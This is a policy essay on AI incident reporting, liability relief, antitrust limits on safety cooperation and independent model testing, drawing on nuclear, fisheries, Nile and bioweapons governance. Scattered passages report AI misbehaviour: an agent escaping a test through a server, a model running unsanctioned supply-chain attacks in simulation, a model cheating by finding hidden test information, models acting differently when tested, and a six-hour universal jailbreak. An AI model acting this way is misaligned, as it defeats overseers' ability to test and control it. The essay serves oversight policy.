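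A narrower safe harbour would protect the report but not the conduct it describes. The hospital could not use the developer's report in court, but it could still sue over the open connection, using its own server records, the original logs and the engineer's testimony. This answers most of the objection, but it protects the developer less than it may appear to, because even a confidential report can lead to an investigation that turns up other evidence.

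Aviation goes further than this narrow version, since the FAA can waive the penalty for an honest mistake as well as protect the report. Its programme for companies is a closer model for AI. The FAA can forgo a fine for an inadvertent violation if the airline discloses it before the FAA learns of it, stops it at once and agrees on a lasting fix, which the FAA then checks. An AI regulator could offer the same terms on its own fines, while leaving victims free to claim compensation and excluding companies that ignored clear warnings.

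In November 2026 the White House's AI task force took up the idea of liability relief, but accounts differ on whom it wants to protect. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg story, reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report them. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. A bank that was hacked despite taking reasonable precautions has a strong claim to leniency. The developer of the agent that hacked it should have to earn leniency by reporting early, because its claim is much weaker.

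A 12-month safe harbour could also expire while a company is still facing a lawsuit or investigation, since these often take longer than a year. Companies are similarly unsure how long they will be protected under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers businesses that exchange information about digital threats and was due to expire in December 2026. Any temporary safe harbour should permanently protect the reports that companies file while it is in force.

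### From a report to a repair

The White House has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report incidents to the federal government, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Receiving the reports is the easy part. Suppose an agent escapes from a test through a server that supplies it with software, and other developers use the same kind of server. A good process might run like this:

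1. By day 3, the developer sends a short notice. An analyst at the authority checks whether the danger is continuing and who else might be exposed.
2. By day 7, the authority alerts the other developers. The alert describes the weakness, how to detect it and how to close it, but leaves out the developer, the model and the victim.
3. By day 14, each recipient says whether it has found the same weakness.
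4. By day 30, the developer submits a corrective plan with a deadline and a responsible manager for each repair.
5. By day 90, the developer or an independent investigator explains the underlying cause, and the authority updates its alert.
6. By day 180, an outside tester tries the same escape again. The authority closes the case only if the attempt fails.

NASA shares lessons well. It sends alerts to organisations that can fix a hazard and publishes a monthly newsletter, but it can't order a repair or check that anyone has made one. For AI, testing the repair matters more than the timetable for making it, because a developer may close one route to a failure and leave the agent just as able to find another. Wei and Heim warn that AI still lacks agreed methods for investigating incidents and evaluating repairs, so the first few corrective plans will involve some guesswork.

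Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle here than companies sometimes suggest. Other developers need to know that the server was an escape route, but not how the agent was trained or what it scored on the test. If the training method caused the incident, the authority could read the full account and send out only a warning about the behaviour. Unpatched security flaws need more care, and the alert should go first to whoever can patch them.

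LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that the AI Act also allows EU regulators to share incident information with their American counterparts. That could help the US government, which has no general reporting law of its own.

### Can rivals share safety information legally?

Competition law bars rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and companies sometimes cite it as a reason not to discuss safety with each other. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies don't need to wait for an exemption.

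Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions worth less (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The suit is about the pace of development, not incident reports. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

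US competition officials have mostly been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect the leading companies from new rivals. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes both. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further, calling the industry's request a ruse.

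Mondaq suggests a 2014 government statement on cybersecurity as a template. It said that sharing technical details of threats and defences was unlikely to break competition law, unlike exchanges about prices, output or business plans. By that standard, one developer could safely tell another that agents can escape through a particular server and explain how to close the gap. Offering to delay its next model until March if the other developer also delayed could break the law, because that concerns business plans.

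Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing statutory safe harbours give only partial protection to companies that coordinate the pace of development. A company with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge the plan, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance. Most of the experts who answered a question on the subject in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance.

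Mandatory reporting would avoid much of the problem. If each developer reports separately to an authority that sends out alerts, the companies can learn from each other's failures without having to agree on anything among themselves.

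## Who should test advanced models, and can testing be made compulsory?

A law can make developers test their models, as the EU's AI Act already does. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and deliberately try to make them misbehave. Giving outsiders a right to repeat the tests is harder. In most countries, outside testers still see only what the developer agrees to show them.

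### Four possible testers

| Tester | Access | Independence | Cost | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | None | Comes out of the developer's own budget | Whatever it likes, within the law |
| A hired outside evaluator | Whatever the developer grants | Partial, because the developer chooses the evaluator and can end the work | Low for a single study, but few people can do it | Its conclusions, usually after the developer has removed confidential material |
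| A government institute | By agreement in Britain and the United States | Independent of the company but not of ministers | About $10 million a year in the United States and £66 million in Britain | Whatever its government and its agreements with developers allow |
| A pooled body for several countries | Could be a legal right, as it is for the EU's AI Office | Fairly high, if members pay reliably | Shared among the members | Whatever the members agree |

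Developers will do most of the testing whatever the law requires, because only they have the model while it is in training. Outside testers are useful mainly for checking results the developer wants to be true.

The EU's code of practice asks signatories to bring in independent evaluators but excuses them if they can't find anyone qualified, which could exempt many companies. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR also works with Britain's institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, so testers that appear separate partly rely on the same people.

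Small states already share aviation inspectors, but no group of countries has yet built a joint laboratory for frontier models. The AI Office is the nearest equivalent.

### What hired evaluators may see and say

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that outside evaluators should control their own findings. Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports.

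Ten days later Anthropic announced its terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. In the top tier, six METR staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, but not access to customer data, legal advice or model architecture. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions in the upper two tiers, and the evaluator can object to them publicly.

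An approval stage may be reasonable while a company gets to know a new evaluator, but it would be a poor legal rule because a first study with alarming findings might never be published.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. That is a sensible minimum, but evaluators also depend on companies for access. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. They needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They praised the access they eventually got, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report.

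More than 200 researchers have signed a letter setting minimum conditions for this work, including control of findings and protection from retaliation. A statute could grant both. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend a safe harbour for outside evaluators, which would let researchers probe a released model without fearing a lawsuit or a cancelled account. This would cost the government almost nothing but would not help with models a company keeps in-house.

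### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

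The main measurement used an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's models climbed this index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities. The benchmarks alone therefore could not show that progress had doubled. Most of the team settled on "about twice" partly because of unpublished evidence.

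Access also showed METR how far Anthropic had got, which an outsider who tested only products on sale would not have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report said AI had not yet made the company's research twice as fast. The private version gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR also saw scores for unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

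The redactions removed key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are, but another evaluator could not repeat the analysis.

Anthropic also narrowed the work midway through, dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable before METR had reached any conclusion. The timing was awkward because Anthropic's chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down. METR did not ask to run the unreleased models and worked only from records and interviews.

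One member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Such conflicts will be common while so few people can evaluate advanced models, so a law should require evaluators to disclose them.

Redaction was much less of a problem in METR's pilot study of early 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from stated exceptions, the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because evidence of how a company sped up its research is useful to its rivals, while evidence that a model misbehaves is mainly embarrassing.

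### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing power worth over £1.5 billion. It evaluated over 30 models between November 2023 and December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The tests covered hacking, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people.

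That trends report combined the results, which makes it hard to hold any one developer to account. The AI Security Institute does sometimes name models, however. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

The release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 showed the limits of voluntary testing. The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards against hacking requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. It released the model to the public even though the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that developers have no duty to act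 on what government testers find. The fix may well have worked, but a right to retest the final version would have been a small addition and would have settled whether it did.

The American centre, part of the Commerce Department, has much less money and less stable leadership. Its name now includes "super intelligence". In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now runs it on an acting basis. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, and members of Congress were asking why. Officials have also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

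Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think the closer relationship might bring the centre more money. Either could happen. A law could reduce the risk of softened findings by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the centre to publish its results by a set date.

### Do testers in different countries get the same answer?

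Nine countries and the EU formed a network of testing institutes in 2024. In its first joint exercise that November, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1. The tests covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented facts that were not in a text it was given.

Singapore led the next, more ambitious exercise in 2025. Testers from eight countries and the EU gave two open models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They tried to draw out help with violent and non-violent crime, breaches of privacy and copyright, and ways round the models' safeguards. People and an AI model both marked the answers.

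The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. A model that refuses to help with a fraud in English may therefore agree in another language, and a regulator that tests only in English would miss this. The AI marker and the human reviewers also disagreed about some answers. Some translations missed the local meaning of a prompt, so testers using the same list sometimes asked different questions.

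A third exercise in 2025 covered AI agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The network treated the exercise mainly as a study of testing methods, which was wise because an agent's score depends heavily on how the tester sets up the task. Britain's institute has since warned that lower-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A government that gives an agent an hour of computing time might declare it safe, while a richer one that allows a week might find that it can break into a bank.

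### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country has joined it.

About every two years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who watch operators and maintenance crews at work and question managers. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The ratings are never made public, but the chief executives learn each other's at a private meeting, and few want to explain a poor rating to their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating can raise a plant's premium.

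The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up INPO. It keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can shut one down. That power mattered at Peach Bottom, also in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the chief executive soon left.

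American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. They produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became far rarer. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC also tightened its rules, and better operators bought many plants. Every plant belongs to INPO, so there is no comparison group for measuring its effect. INPO and the NRC also both missed serious corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where leaking acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel by 2002.

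An AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would find it harder to borrow experts from the companies it inspects, as INPO does. In the 1980s most American power companies had local monopolies, so an engineer from another company was not a competitor. AI developers do compete, and Reuters reports that they have discussed barring an evaluator who works inside one company from working at another at the same time. A permanent staff could do the inspections instead, at a higher cost.

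The United States also has no AI equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Peach Bottom case suggests that private criticism alone would not change the behavior of managers determined to resist it. Confidential peer review could help a regulator but would be a weak replacement for one.

### What a compulsory test would need

The first requirement is a test that gives similar results when someone else runs it. A law can require testers to record the model version, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the marking method, though it can't make the test reliable. It should also make them keep the full record of what an agent did. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, points out that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake along the way.

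Legislators must then decide whether a model has to reach a pass mark. That could work for some abilities. For instance, the law could forbid the release of a model that can carry out a complete attack on a realistic company network unless it has stronger safeguards. A pass mark would not yet work for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the available benchmarks. She worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. For risks like this, it would be more honest to require companies to publish their evidence and explain why they consider the model safe than to require a particular score.

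Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, even if nobody planned it. Volkswagen did this deliberately with diesel cars sold until 2015, using software that detected the official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. The EU later added tests on real roads. Testers of AI models can similarly use tasks copied from ordinary work, keep some of them secret, and read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Business Standard also reports that METR caught an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheating by finding hidden information about the tests, so testers need to check how a model got its answer as well as whether the answer was right.

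Testers need good security, because anyone who wants to steal a frontier model or learn its weaknesses may find them an easier target than the developer. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May they tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed, as METR (2026) disclosed. Neither attack seems to have reached sensitive information. Having testers work on the developer's premises and equipment reduces the risk, but it also lets the developer watch what they do.

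Finally, a developer that sells in 30 countries should not have to take 30 versions of the same test. The EU avoids this repetition for cars by requiring all member countries to accept an approval from any one national authority, but manufacturers can choose which authority to ask. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU gave the European Commission power to recheck approved cars and fine their makers.

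The OECD has a more cautious arrangement for chemicals. Since 1981 its members have accepted safety data from one another's inspected laboratories, but each government still decides whether to allow a chemical. That suits AI better, since Japan could accept British results on a model's hacking ability, test the model in Japanese itself and reach its own decision. The joint exercises suggest that the two countries would first have to agree on test settings and how to score the results.

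### Approval before release or publication of results

In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, while the government crash-tests some models and publishes the results. Medicines need approval before anyone can sell them. Some bills before Congress would treat frontier models more like medicines.

A major advantage of approval over publishing test results is that it can prevent irreversible harm. Britain's institute published that it had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, but knowing this did not protect a company from a hacker who had found another way through. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, publishing the result might even increase the danger.

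But approval requires a regulator that can evaluate the models. A centre with $10 million a year and no permanent leader would either approve models it had barely examined or delay harmless ones. Established companies could also withstand delays better than new ones. And a rule that applies only at release would miss models used inside a company, such as those METR learned about at Anthropic.

A waiting period would be a reasonable compromise. The developer would send its test results to the authority a month before release or wide internal use, and could go ahead unless the authority objected. The authority could block a model only if it posed one of a short list of extreme dangers, and would publish a summary of the results for every model. It would run its own tests mainly on the few models that worried it most.

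### Tests that go out of date

One objection to compulsory testing is that a test named in a statute would become outdated as quickly as Anthropic's tests for automated research did. METR found that the length of task AI agents could complete alone had doubled about every seven months over six years. At that pace, agents would go from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in 21 months. The EU took about three years to pass the AI Act, so a test that was far too hard for models when legislators proposed it could be too easy by the time it became law.

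This is a reason to keep specific tests out of the statute, but the law can still require testing. It can specify who must test, at what stages, with what access and records, and who receives the results. A standards body can then choose the tests and replace them. North America's power grid is already regulated this way.

Standards bodies can be slow, and the companies they regulate often supply most of their experts. An AI law could force a regular review by making each test expire after a year unless the standards body renewed it. Once every new model passes a test, the regulator should also be able to order a replacement, as FERC can for grid standards.

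## When do binding arrangements stall?

Binding arrangements tend to stall when a country or company whose cooperation matters does better without them. Vague definitions, staff shortages and fear of what a report might reveal can also delay a rule, even one that most governments support.

### The Nile and one unresolved clause

President Abdel Fattah El-Sisi said in October 2026 that the Nile supplies more than 98% of Egypt's renewable water, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Calls for Hydro-Diplomacy On Shared Rivers*. About 85% of the river's flow comes from the Ethiopian highlands. A 1959 agreement gives Egypt 55.5 billion cubic metres a year and Sudan 18.5 billion. No country further upstream took part, according to allAfrica's *135 Years of Disputes Over the Nile*.

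In 1999 water ministers launched the Nile Basin Initiative, a voluntary and temporary body for planning joint projects while governments negotiated a treaty. By June 2007 they had agreed on everything except Article 14(b), on water security. According to an annex to the *Agreement on the Nile River Basin Cooperative Framework*, every country except Egypt and Sudan accepted a promise "not to significantly affect the water security of any other Nile Basin State". Egypt wanted to rule out any adverse effect and to protect "current uses and rights".

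If an Ethiopian irrigation scheme reduced Egypt's supply by 1 billion cubic metres a year, just under 2% of its share, Ethiopia could argue under the majority's wording that the loss was not significant. The same scheme would probably break the treaty under Egypt's wording. By accepting Egypt's wording, the upstream countries would also have endorsed a division of the river that Egypt and Sudan had made without them.

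Seven countries went ahead anyway and opened the Nile Basin treaty for signature in May 2010. It needed six ratifications, which came slowly. The Nile Basin Initiative's *Cooperative Framework Agreement* lists two in 2013, then one each in 2015, 2019, 2023 and 2024. The treaty took effect on 13 October 2024 without Egypt and Sudan.

The negotiators left Article 14(b) for a new Nile commission to resolve within six months of its establishment. But in August 2026 Ethiopia's water minister said that Egyptian and Sudanese opposition was slowing the commission's creation (Ranked News, 2026). Egypt wants a consensus first. Its minister has pointed out that the countries outside the treaty hold about 52% of the basin's population (Eye Radio, *Egypt calls for inclusive dialogue on Nile Basin governance*).

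Ethiopia built Africa's largest hydroelectric dam on the Blue Nile and inaugurated it in September 2025. The reservoir holds about 74 billion cubic metres, as much as the yearly shares of Egypt and Sudan combined. allAfrica's *Long After Ethiopia Completes GERD, Egypt, Sudan Invoke Nile Water Rights* reports that the two countries still want a binding agreement on how Ethiopia runs the dam. Ethiopia can run it without an agreement, and Egypt could keep claiming its 1959 share without joining the treaty, so each side has preferred no deal to the one the other wanted.

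Sudan may be the worst affected. Egypt's irrigation minister says Sudan cannot operate its own dams properly without knowing how much water Ethiopia will release and when (Elkabany and Sio, 2026, *Egypt says it won't allow new Ethiopian dams on Nile River*). The minister has an obvious interest in blaming Ethiopia, but the practical problem is real. The treaty that Egypt and Sudan rejected obliges its members to exchange data regularly and to warn of emergencies without delay. The two countries stayed out because of a different clause.

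Governments negotiating over AI could avoid this by putting incident warnings in a separate agreement from more contentious subjects, such as limits on training or access to chips.

### Fishing quotas that members can refuse

Regional fisheries bodies set catch limits for fish that cross borders or live on the high seas. Some decide by consensus, so a single member can block a limit. Others vote, but many of these let a member opt out of a measure by objecting to it, according to Schatz, a legal scholar. GTA, TUPA and WWF's *Registering objections to conservation and management measures (CMMs) in the IOTC* (2023) quotes a 2009 comment on the Indian Ocean's tuna commission that called this a "fundamental flaw", because members could opt out without giving reasons or facing consequences.

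In 1995 the fisheries body for the north-west Atlantic gave the EU 3,400 tonnes of a 27,000-tonne quota for Greenland halibut. The EU objected and set itself a quota of more than 18,000 tonnes. That March, Canadian officers seized a Spanish trawler in international waters. Canada and the EU settled the next month and agreed to place an observer on every Canadian and European vessel in the fishery.

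Binding arrangements can also stall when governments agree on a total but not on how to divide it, as with mackerel in the north-east Atlantic. Suppose scientists advise a catch of 100 tonnes and four countries accept the figure. If each then claims 35 tonnes, they will catch 140. Actual mackerel catches have followed a similar pattern, averaging 39% above the scientific advice over 15 years, according to *Small pelagic fish* by the MSC, which certifies sustainable fisheries. At talks in October 2026, governments again accepted the advised totals for herring and blue whiting but did not agree on how to divide them, according to Fishnews, a Russian trade publication.

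In 2026 Russia raised its own mackerel quota to 67,548 tonnes. The other members of the regional commission outvoted it and limited its catch in international waters to 1,495 tonnes, and Russia objected. But the other members don't need Russia's consent to act against Russian vessels that exceed the limit. The measure also forbids them to refuel these vessels or take fish from them. *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (Perishable News, 2026), which carries the European Commission's account, reports that the EU, Britain and Iceland went further and closed their ports to such vessels.

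The failure seems to go beyond Russia, which the Commission blames in particular. The Commission puts Russia's quota at 22.5% of the permitted total, which implies a total of about 300,000 tonnes, compared with the roughly 174,000 that scientists had advised.

Fish stocks under these bodies are generally in poor condition. *Failing the high seas* (Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly, 2010) assessed 18 of the bodies and found that two-thirds of the stocks they managed were depleted or overfished. A newer analysis led by Duke University researchers found 56% of stocks overexploited or in decline (Global Seafood Alliance, *Analysis finds high seas fisheries management failing to meet mandates*). It also scored 16 bodies on 100 questions about their management, and they averaged 45.5 out of 100 (Mongabay, *Study finds more laggards than leaders among high seas fisheries managers*, 2025).

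These studies can't show how much of the damage came from opt-outs, because illegal fishing and warming seas affect the same stocks. An FAO review adds that voting procedures may make little difference if governments don't want to agree. Countries might also refuse to join a body that could bind them against their will.

Guggisberg describes a sensible compromise used by the South Pacific's fisheries body. A member may object to a measure only if it unjustifiably discriminates against that member or conflicts with international law. The member must then adopt an equivalent measure of its own, and a review panel automatically examines the objection. Under a similar rule in an AI agreement, a country that refused a 15-day reporting deadline would have to show that its own system produced equally useful warnings.

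### The inspections that never began

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add inspections.

By spring 2001 the chairman had a compromise text of about 200 pages. Governments would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and a new international body would visit some of them at random. A country could also request an investigation if it suspected another of cheating.

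The United States rejected the text that July. American officials argued that visits could expose trade secrets, such as a drug company's production methods, and sensitive work on defences against germ weapons. They also doubted that inspectors would catch violators. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or grow anthrax, and a government could destroy a small stock before the inspectors arrived.

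Both objections had some force, but the obvious remedy for one makes the other worse. Inspectors with full access are more likely to find a weapon, but also to see a company's secrets. The draft put more weight on protecting secrets, letting the host decide what visitors could see on routine visits. Its supporters, including the EU, thought that even limited visits would make cheating harder and give governments a lawful way to follow up suspicions.

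Commercial secrecy only partly explains the failure. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, includes routine inspections of private factories, and the American chemical industry supported it. Verification is easier for chemical weapons than for biological ones because a chemical arsenal usually requires tonnes of material, while a few living cells can grow into a dangerous stock.

The other governments did not go ahead without the United States. An inspection system without it would have missed much of the world's biotechnology industry. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the meeting broke up without agreement. Governments did not set up a new working group on strengthening the convention until 2022.

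METR's assessment of Anthropic relied on evidence that the company would not let it publish, and an AI test may find nothing only because the tester ran out of time. Regulators can still start with incident reports, which require less access than inspections.

### Why one reluctant party can set the terms

Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, described the basic problem in his 1980 study of the same north-east Atlantic fisheries, *The Politics of International Fisheries Management*. If a rule needs every important party's agreement, and the parties judge it only on its own merits, it can be no stronger than the least enthusiastic party will accept.

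Suppose three hypothetical governments want a common deadline for reporting AI incidents. A needs at least 3 days, B at least 15 and C at least 30. Each wants the shortest deadline it can accept.

| How they decide | Deadline | An incident discovered on 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 30 days for everyone | Report due by 31 March |
| Two votes bind everyone | 15 days for everyone, against C's wishes | Report due by 16 March |
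| Two votes decide, but a member may opt out | 15 days in A and B, and whatever C chooses in C | Report due by 16 March in A and B |
| A and B go ahead alone | 15 days in A and B, and no common rule in C | Report due by 16 March in A and B |

Underdal's second assumption suggests a solution. A could pay for C's reporting office if C accepts 15 days, much as the Netherlands paid upstream polluters to clean up the Rhine.

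Going ahead without C also works better for AI than for fishing. If A and B catch less mackerel, C's boats can take the fish they leave. But if A and B require a report from every company that sells to their citizens, a developer with customers in all three countries must report by 16 March, and A and B can warn C. C gets the warning without accepting the duty, which may seem unfair but does A and B no harm. The main gap is that the requirement doesn't cover developers that sell only in C.

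In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), James Fearon explained why governments that all want a deal may still take years to reach one. They first have to agree on one of several possible deals and then keep to it. If they expect to work together for a long time, they have reason to keep their promises, because they would lose future cooperation if they cheated. But they also have reason to hold out for better terms, because the deal will last a long time.

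Suppose C's companies lose 1 unit a year more under a 15-day deadline than under a 30-day one, and C loses 3 units from missed warnings every year without a deal. If the deal will last 20 years, C loses 20 units by accepting the shorter deadline, so it could refuse to sign for several years and still gain if the others eventually gave in. If the deal expires after two years, C loses only 2 units by accepting, which is less than it would lose by holding out for one year. A short first term should therefore bring quicker agreement, although C might reopen the argument at every renewal.

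Fearon's theory fits the mackerel dispute well. Governments can usually agree on a total catch limit, which lasts one year, but not on shares, which could last for decades. The theory also fits the Nile dispute, where Egypt was defending a permanent allocation.

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), asked when governments should want a fully binding agreement. They judged agreements by how legally binding they are, how precise, and how far they let an outside body interpret and apply them. An agreement weak on any of these is to some extent soft law. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, is legally binding, but Csernatoni notes in *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024) that it lacks a robust enforcement mechanism.

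Abbott and Snidal thought soft law worked better when governments were unsure what a rule would do, or when it would take sensitive decisions away from them. Hard law was worth the trouble when cheating was tempting and difficult to detect. Both descriptions fit AI. The choice of safety tests should stay flexible because tests go out of date, but the duty to report incidents should be hard law because hiding them is tempting and often easy.

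### Six signs that a rule will stall

The three cases and the theory suggest six conditions that make a stall more likely. An outsider can check each of them before the outcome is known.

1. A powerful party does better outside. Compare what it would give up by joining with what it would lose by staying out.
2. The parties have no agreed trigger. Give officials from each side the same ten incidents and see whether they pick the same ones to report.
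3. There is no funded secretariat. Check whether it has staff in post and a budget that doesn't depend on one donor.
4. Information harms whoever provides it. Ask what a rival, a court or an attacker could do with a typical report.
5. The body that receives confidential reports also punishes. Check whether it can fine a company because of what the company reported.
6. People are forgetting the accident. Count the months since it happened and see whether a final text is ready for a vote.

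The next table applies these conditions to four cases from AI policy and cybersecurity. The entries are judgements, and readers could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Condition | EU delay to reporting on high-risk systems | US dispute over pre-emption | US cyber-reporting rule | Regional bodies without regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful party better off outside | Partly. Firms gain from delay but would lose a huge market by leaving | Yes. Opponents of regulation gain if state laws fall and no federal duty replaces them | No. Covered firms can't opt out, though they can lobby | Yes. The leading developers are based elsewhere |
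| No agreed trigger | Yes. Guidance is late and key terms are vague | Yes. The bills define incidents differently | Yes. Critics thought the draft far too broad | Yes |
| No funded secretariat | Partly. Some national authorities are not ready | Yes. The bills would create a new regulator | No. The agency already exists | Mostly. ASEAN has only chosen a location |
| Information harms its provider | Partly | Yes, without a safe harbour | Partly. The law limits how others can use reports | Unknown, because nobody has to report |
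| Confidential learning mixed with punishment | Yes | Probably, if one regulator receives reports and blocks models | Mostly no. Officials can't regulate a firm using its report alone | No. These bodies can't punish anyone |
| Fading memory | Not applicable. No single accident prompted the law | Not yet. The Hugging Face intrusion was in July 2026 | Yes. The Colonial Pipeline attack was in May 2021 | Not applicable |

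The missing trigger is the only condition that clearly applies to all four. It is also one of the easiest to fix, because officials can test a draft definition of the trigger on past incidents before anyone votes on it. A powerful opponent is much harder to overcome, and in the American case a better definition alone is unlikely to be enough.

The list is based on three failures, so it naturally fits them. It would have been a poor guide to the American power grid, where Congress took six years to pass a draft law that already had broad support. The EU is a fairer test. If the final guidance is clear and national authorities have staff by December 2027, reporting on high-risk systems should start on time. If reporting is delayed again despite both, the list is missing something important.

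### Do disasters unlock binding rules?

Disasters led to binding rules for power grids and nuclear safety, but other disasters have led to no such rules, or only to slow and partial ones.

In autumn 2001, a few months after the United States rejected the inspection protocol, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died. Despite public fear and a nearly finished text, the United States moved to end the talks that December. The protocol's inspectors would have looked for government weapons programmes, and few people could see how they would have stopped the letters. Congress instead passed a law in 2002 that tightened controls on American laboratories holding dangerous microbes, and the FBI later concluded that the spores had come from a US Army laboratory.

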